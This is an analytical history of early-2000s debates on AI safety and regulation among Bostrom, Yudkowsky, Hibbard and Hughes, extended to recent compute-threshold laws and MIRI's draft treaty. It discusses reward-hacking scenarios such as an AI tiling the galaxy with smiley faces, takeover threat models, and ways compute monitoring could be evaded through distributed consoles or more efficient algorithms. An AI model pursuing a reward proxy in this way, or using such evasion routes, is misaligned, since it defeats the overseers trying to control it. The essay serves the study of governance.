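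Bostrom put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though these figures seem to call for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny share of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he concluded that, for anyone who wants to maximize total well-being, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

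People who care only about those who exist now, or who will exist anyway, cannot reason this way. Bostrom thought they would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a global catastrophe, and the 60-week figure is an attempt to do this. On both views, it is worth waiting a year to make extinction one percentage point less likely, but the two views differ on whether it is worth waiting for decades.

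The FAQ supports both speed and safety. Bostrom insisted in it that existing people are not disposable, which favours speed, but his rule about minimizing existential risk favours safety. In 2002 he had written that if a good future has to include the people already alive, even a smooth transition eighty years later could count as an existential disaster, but he left the question open. Later writers mostly took up the case for safety. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they often use that phrase for what would be lost through extinction, although Bostrom coined it for what is lost through delay.

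### What Yudkowsky meant by Friendly AI

Bostrom wrote in the FAQ that a superintelligence should have friendliness to humans as its top goal, and referred readers to Yudkowsky for the details. Yudkowsky had sent a draft to the Extropians list in April 2001, after eight months of work (*"Friendly AI" appears at last!*). The finished version came out in June.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world, including AI far beyond that point. He therefore rejected any safeguard that works only while an AI is unintelligent or misinformed, and advised designers not to count on restraining an AI by force. He said they should assume that it might become superintelligent within weeks or hours, and that they would get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

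He wanted an AI that would try to find and correct errors in its own goals, rather than one that followed a long list of rules, because programmers would almost certainly make mistakes. In his comparison, an AI typing the word "friendly" would delete a stray "q" because the letter was not part of its plan. He wanted the AI to treat a programmer's mistake about its goals the same way, as an accident that made it different from what the programmer intended. He thought it should even be able to correct mistakes in the programmer's philosophy.

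Yudkowsky also wanted to keep the programmers' personal opinions out of the AI's morality. He divided a human mind into three layers: features that nearly all humans share, abilities and emotions that vary in strength from person to person, and personal beliefs. The AI would base its morality on the first two layers. He imagined adding everyone's preferences together. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, because each person favours someone different, while shared altruism would accumulate. Until the AI had worked this out, it would respect people's choices, avoid causing involuntary pain or death, and try to grant requests.

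Selfishness might cancel out in this way, but other faults would not. If most people despise the same minority, combining their preferences makes the prejudice stronger. Yudkowsky expected the AI to correct such faults by better reasoning, so the result depended heavily on what counted as better. He admitted that part of the scheme was "still very tentative".

### Hibbard's objections

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003), Hibbard criticized this weakness in the plan. He complained that the Singularity Institute used terms such as "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions" without any rigorous standard, and left programmers or the AI itself to decide what they meant. He expected rich organizations to define them in their own interest, which is partly why he wanted government regulation.

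He also argued that only a superintelligence could apply Yudkowsky's definition of friendliness, because doing so would require understanding most of humanity well enough to separate everyone's mind into layers. Until a machine could do this, it would learn under whatever values its programmers had chosen.

This second objection is especially serious because the early values determine whether the machine ever tries to finish the job. Yudkowsky's interim rule about respecting people's choices answers it partially but not rigorously. He had a reason to avoid exact definitions, since a fixed definition probably contains a mistake, and a machine that cannot question the definition will never correct it. Hibbard's own plan, to make human happiness the goal of the machine's learning, also left a key term undefined.

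By June 2006 Yudkowsky had given up the plan himself. He told the mailing lists that he no longer supported the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*, and Hibbard kept the message on his website. In a later message Yudkowsky said he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in the work that was correct, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

### Smiley faces

That month's exchange was about Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Programmers would then build the result permanently into more intelligent machines, which would receive a reward when people were happy. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to repeat whatever is rewarded. Yudkowsky quoted the suggestion in his draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* and asked whether a superintelligence built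 this way would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

Hibbard and Yudkowsky copied their messages to wta-talk and extropy-chat, although extropy-chat was rejecting Hibbard's posts and he had to ask someone to forward one. Hibbard thought the example absurd because a machine that could not tell a smiley face from a person would not be intelligent enough to take over the galaxy. He asked Yudkowsky to decide whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness.

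Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell smiley faces from smiling people, but the danger was that it would count both as happiness. He described an AI whose trainers label a few pictures of smiling people as good examples and pictures of dogs, cats, boats and cars as bad ones. The AI later sees smiley faces. The training pictures fit both a rule that includes smiley faces and a rule that excludes them. Nothing in the new pictures shows which rule the trainers had in mind, and a bigger computer would not supply the missing information.

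He supported this with a much-repeated story, possibly a legend, about a US Army program that was meant to spot camouflaged tanks but learned to recognize cloudy days instead. Trainers might not notice or correct a similar mistake in a young AI, because it could not yet make molecular smiley faces. Once the AI was superintelligent, the reward from countless tiny faces would outweigh any number of human frowns.

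Hibbard replied that people do agree about such cases, and that a machine could learn to agree with them if agreement earned it rewards. He had already dropped the idea of giving the machine a permanent, built-in way to recognize happiness. In his 2004 design, one part of the machine keeps learning what humans and human happiness are, and the people it currently recognizes reward it by agreeing with it. Another part learns how to make those people happy. He also listed conditions to block obvious disasters. For example, the machine would count a dead person as extremely unhappy, so it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people.

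Yudkowsky thought the new design had the same flaw. The machine might fill the galaxy with tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", which could satisfy its measure of agreement just as smiley faces had satisfied the earlier design's measure of happiness.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would understand what people mean by happiness, but a machine can understand what its trainers meant and still pursue whatever its reward measures. The 2004 design also uses the machine's current idea of a human to determine whose agreement counts, so an early mistake in that idea could prevent its own correction.

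Hibbard replied, reasonably, that if Yudkowsky was right to doubt that reinforcement learning could produce real intelligence, it could not produce a dangerous superintelligence either. That doubt has held up less well than Yudkowsky's warning, since developers now use reinforcement learning, along with other methods, to train their most capable models.

They also disagreed about how much certainty to demand. Hibbard did not believe anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so he would accept a design that made friendliness more likely. Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard seemed to think Friendly AI was a fairly easy theoretical problem and that the main difficulty was political.

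## Regulation: whether governments could make AI safer

Hibbard saw safe AI largely as a political problem, as Yudkowsky said. In his critique of May 2003, Hibbard called for a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce safety rules. Yudkowsky replied on 26 May by asking for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a safe singularity more likely if the government tried to enforce it. He said that no supporter of regulation had yet been able to provide one. Hibbard tried to do so three days later.

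### Researchers and their employers

Yudkowsky expected governments to do harm. In a 2001 message, *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, he said there was a good chance that the government would interfere and "mess up the Singularity". In *Creating Friendly AI* he predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He also thought rules were unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the safety problem.

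Hibbard answered that the owners of the most powerful AIs, not researchers, would choose what the machines valued. Researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, and many would want AI to serve everyone. But they would publish their ideas, sell them or develop them for an employer, and a government might seize them. The most powerful AIs would run on computers worth $5 billion, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Corporate owners would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He concluded that only a strong public movement, working through elected governments, could force the owners to protect everyone else.

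Hibbard was right about the importance of money, since the leading models now come from companies that can afford enormous data centres, and those companies decide what their researchers build. The weakness in his argument is that his own list of dangerous owners includes governments, which he relied on voters to control. Yudkowsky did not share that faith in voters. "There is no divine right of democracy," he wrote in a message that Hibbard kept on his website, and he thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Both may have been right, since an elected government may be the only body strong enough to overrule a rich company and still not know what to require of it.

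Goertzel suggested that the real disagreement was about speed. If a single clever design could improve itself to superintelligence almost at once, inspectors would arrive too late, but gradual progress would give them time to act. Hibbard expected the first truly intelligent machines to be decades away, and the singularity to follow years or decades later. He believed that regulation would be counterproductive until some project made a breakthrough, and that the public would demand regulation once machines started to surprise people.

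He considered a ban impossible, for much the same reasons as More, and put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. He did not derive that figure, though much of his argument depended on it. He answered the objection that rules would slow only the careful projects by arguing that outlaws would have to hide their computers and designers, while a lawful project might have resources like those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He worried more about countries that refused to regulate AI, and could only hope that democracies would become more numerous and cooperative in time.

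### Hibbard's draft rule

Hibbard, who admitted he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, proposed a one-sentence rule. Any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations a second must have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value, meaning the only thing it starts out being rewarded for. He guessed that N should be about 10¹⁵ (a million billion). He wanted the limit to be high enough to leave ordinary computing unregulated, but low enough that machines below it could not be much more intelligent than humans. Harmless learning programs that needed more speed could get exemptions.

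He described two ways to enforce this. In the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit, though it could hire contractors and run several competing designs. In the looser version, the government would also license outside projects and place inspectors in their design teams, and the designers would have to prove they were complying.

Inspectors would find illegal projects mainly through hardware, because few factories make chips. Hibbard set a threshold for single chips at N divided by 1,000 or 10,000, which comes to 10¹² or 10¹¹ operations a second. Chips above it could carry a detector that shut them down if they were working together in a large cluster whose owner had no inspection certificate. He took the idea from an industry plan, which he opposed, to build copyright protection into chips. Alternatively, the government could ban open sales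 of such chips and allow them only in inspected computer centres. Police would recruit informers among AI designers. Treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the limit, and international bodies would coordinate inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology.

The plan was specific enough to debate, which was half of what Yudkowsky had asked for. Whether it would improve the odds depends partly on the happiness clause. Hibbard's next reply shows that Yudkowsky objected to the clause at once, on the same grounds as in their later dispute over smiley faces. If Yudkowsky was right, the law would force every licensed project to make the same mistake. Even without the clause, the hardware limits could be useful, because a government could use them to control who builds powerful AI.

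### Counting operations

Hardware has since reached Hibbard's limits. NVIDIA's (2023) datasheet for the H100, one of the most common AI chips of the mid-2020s, lists several speeds because a chip works faster when it handles numbers less precisely. Some of the figures also assume a shortcut that doubles the speed by skipping multiplications by zero.

| Kind of arithmetic | Operations a second | Compared with N (10¹⁵) | Compared with the 10¹² chip threshold |
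|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 trillion | 7% | 67 times |
| 16-bit, no shortcut | 990 trillion | 99% | 990 times |
| 16-bit, with shortcut | 1,979 trillion | 198% | 1,979 times |
| 8-bit, with shortcut | 3,958 trillion | 396% | 3,958 times |

One chip therefore reaches or exceeds the main limit depending on the counting method, which Hibbard did not specify. It far exceeds the chip threshold by any method. Companies train their best models on thousands of such chips, and nobody has built a superintelligence on one. Enforcing the rule today would mean inspecting or exempting a vast number of harmless machines.

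On the other hand, the limit would be too high if AI needed less computing power than Hibbard guessed. He raised this problem in a list of "wild cards". In one, an AI project named Novamente reaches human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations a second. That is a ten-thousandth of N, so a single chip that anyone could legally buy would be enough. In another, Saddam Hussein buys a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hires brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan. Together the consoles would reach N if each managed 10⁹ operations a second, which is far below either chip threshold, so none would carry a detector. Hibbard accepted that no plan could cover every case and that regulators would have to adapt.

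Better algorithms have made the Novamente problem routine. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that rate continued, achieving the same result would take only a ten-thousandth of the computation in a little over five years.

Recent laws count the total operations used to train a model, whereas Hibbard counted operations per second. The total is a better measure, because a slow machine can do as much work as a fast one if it runs for longer. But it can also miss very capable models. California's SB 53, an AI safety law passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models that his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier.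 In June Anthropic had already proposed cutting the threshold to a tenth of its current level, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted companies to set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. A limit on loss would account for better algorithms, because it measures how well the model predicts text instead of how much computation was used to train it. But Kaplan pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within the limit and still make a model much more capable.

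More efficient algorithms weaken a limit on computation but don't make it useless. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that Anthropic's figures were very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring computers. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. He guessed that even with the newest methods, matching one of Anthropic's strongest models would take about 10²⁶ operations. Another commenter thought secret projects would be easier than treaty planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. On that view, a limit delays dangerous AI, and regulators must keep lowering it.

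### The Singularity Summit

In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, on 10 May 2006, Hibbard complained that no speaker at a forthcoming Stanford conference favoured regulating intelligent machines. He went through the speakers one by one. Bostrom had written about regulating nanotechnology and biotechnology, but Hibbard knew of nothing in which he advocated regulating AI. Bostrom came close to doing so in the WTA's FAQ, where he proposed a burden of proof.

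Kurzweil favoured regulating the other two technologies but was pessimistic about regulating AI, because he thought a greater intelligence would always get around measures devised by a lesser one. He hoped that AI would share human values once people had merged with it. Hibbard replied that designers should build AI that does not want to harm people, and that some humans' values had already caused others much misery. He added that if a few people became far more intelligent and kept their competitive instincts, they might create a society that most people would reject.

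Hibbard wrote that Yudkowsky was clear about the dangers of AI and equally clear about his contempt for regulation. He suspected that the Singularity Institute intended to build the first AI itself and have it take over the world before governments could react, an outcome he thought very unlikely. The same day, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard asked the organizers to ask Yudkowsky who, except governments, would enforce his design if that was not the plan.

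A safe design protects nobody if another developer builds an unsafe one first. Without regulation, Yudkowsky's institute would have to build AI before anyone else or persuade every serious competitor to adopt its methods.

Hibbard thought Hughes was the obvious person to speak for regulation. Hughes joined Hibbard's thread the same day and agreed that people had given the regulatory approach too little attention. Partly for tactical reasons, he wanted transhumanists to propose "moderate regulations" against hostile uses of AI and runaway AI. He expected calls for complete prohibition, and thought such proposals would forestall them and lead society to allow progress to continue.

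Hibbard and Hughes wanted similar laws for different reasons. Hibbard thought AI would almost certainly be unsafe without them, while Hughes also wanted to keep the technology legal. A rule may reassure the public without being strong enough to prevent a disaster.

### Hughes's global agencies

Hughes gave a fuller argument the next year in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007). He agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, and thought that even a slight chance of such a huge catastrophe deserved dramatic action. But he argued that bans fail when a technology is "dual-use", meaning it has both peaceful and destructive uses. Countries wanted nuclear power, for example, and its fuel can also be used in bombs. Like More, he thought a ban would leave honest countries without defences against cheats. He thought voluntary codes could buy time,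 but that only global agencies could fully control the dangers. These agencies would need the power to inspect laboratories, and violators would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force.

Hughes's own history of arms control shows how hard this would be. The IAEA has inspectors, but the United Nations could not make Iraq, Iran or North Korea cooperate with them. The treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors, and in 2001 the Bush administration abandoned talks on adding some. Hughes wrote incorrectly that it had withdrawn from the treaty itself. He rejected bans because countries would never agree to them, yet he admitted that powerful global agencies might sound just as quixotic. His plan would require less of countries than a ban, since they could keep the benefits of the technology. But they would have to open their military and company laboratories to inspectors,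 which they had refused to do even to control weapons.

Hughes also disagreed with Hibbard about where inspectors should look. Hibbard expected AI to appear in huge computer centres. Hughes thought the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant to AI, so surveillance would have to cover the world's information networks. He proposed that the public and private groups that fight computer viruses should work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to watch for "self-willed" systems. Hibbard has been closer to the truth about how developers build the most capable AI. Hughes's network would be more useful against a program that had already escaped and was copying itself between computers.

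Hughes had a further reason for watching the internet, which he wrote had become as complex as a human brain. If self-awareness emerges from complex information processing, he argued, a self-willed mind might already arise there spontaneously. This is doubtful, because complexity alone does not make a system intelligent, and the internet's computers do separate jobs for separate owners, with nothing to reward them for acting as one mind. Computer viruses do compete to spread, but they can do so without understanding anything. Developers have since produced capable AI by training it deliberately and at great expense.

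Hughes doubted that programmers could remove the danger by giving machines fixed moral rules. The novelist Isaac Asimov had imagined robots with unalterable laws that put human welfare and obedience above the robots' own interests. Hughes thought a mind that could learn and change would probably follow such rules only about as well as people follow their moral education, though secure constraints and failsafes might still be possible. If he was right, Hibbard's rule could fix a machine's first value by law without controlling what the machine did later.

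Hughes expected "techno-libertarians" to see his agencies as little better than a ban, because they believed free markets develop technology fastest and most safely. He replied that most innovation in the twentieth century came from large university, corporate and military laboratories that worked under regulation. Governments could also speed up safety research by paying for it. Private firms neglect such research because protection against a hypothetical disaster is hard to sell, so he wanted to tax the firms that create the risk.

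Regulation and innovation can coexist, but far more intrusive rules, such as the official review Hughes wanted for some research before publication, might do more harm. Hughes shared More's worry about industry capturing its regulators, and reported complaints that the international food standards body consulted companies far more than public health advocates. His remedy, like Hibbard's, was constant popular pressure. But he wanted the agencies in place before the threats emerged, when the public would have little reason to demand them.

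### Yudkowsky's change of position

Yudkowsky now wants stricter controls than either man proposed. In his 2023 article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called on governments to track every sale of the graphics chips used for AI and to cap the computing power anyone could use for training. Governments would lower the cap as algorithms improved. He allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries.

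In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in the book's online supplement, would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require developers to report runs above 10²² in advance. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running nonstop at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small group would need a larger cluster to break the training limit quickly.

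Much of the draft resembles Hibbard's plan. Inspectors would track chips from the factory, chips might contain monitoring devices, insiders would report violations, and an international agency would oversee the system. The draft also deals with Hibbard's Novamente problem by restricting research into more efficient training methods. This restriction brings back Joy's original idea of giving up knowledge, and officials would have to decide which ideas were too dangerous to pursue.

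Yudkowsky's change is easier to understand if we compare what officials would have to do under each rule. Hibbard's rule required them to judge whether a design was safe, which Yudkowsky thought Congress could not do. To enforce a halt, they would mostly count chips and operations, although the research restrictions would need expert judgement. Someone can therefore distrust a government's understanding of AI and still want it to stop development. The draft has no equivalent of the happiness clause because it is not meant to identify a safe way to build superintelligence.

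The supplement's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* accepts that some countries might be reckless enough to continue, and calls for strict enforcement against them. In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers published a longer version of the agreement, which MIRI's *Summary* condenses. They believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that the political will to do so did not yet exist. In 2003, Hibbard had thought that only a broad public movement could create that political will.
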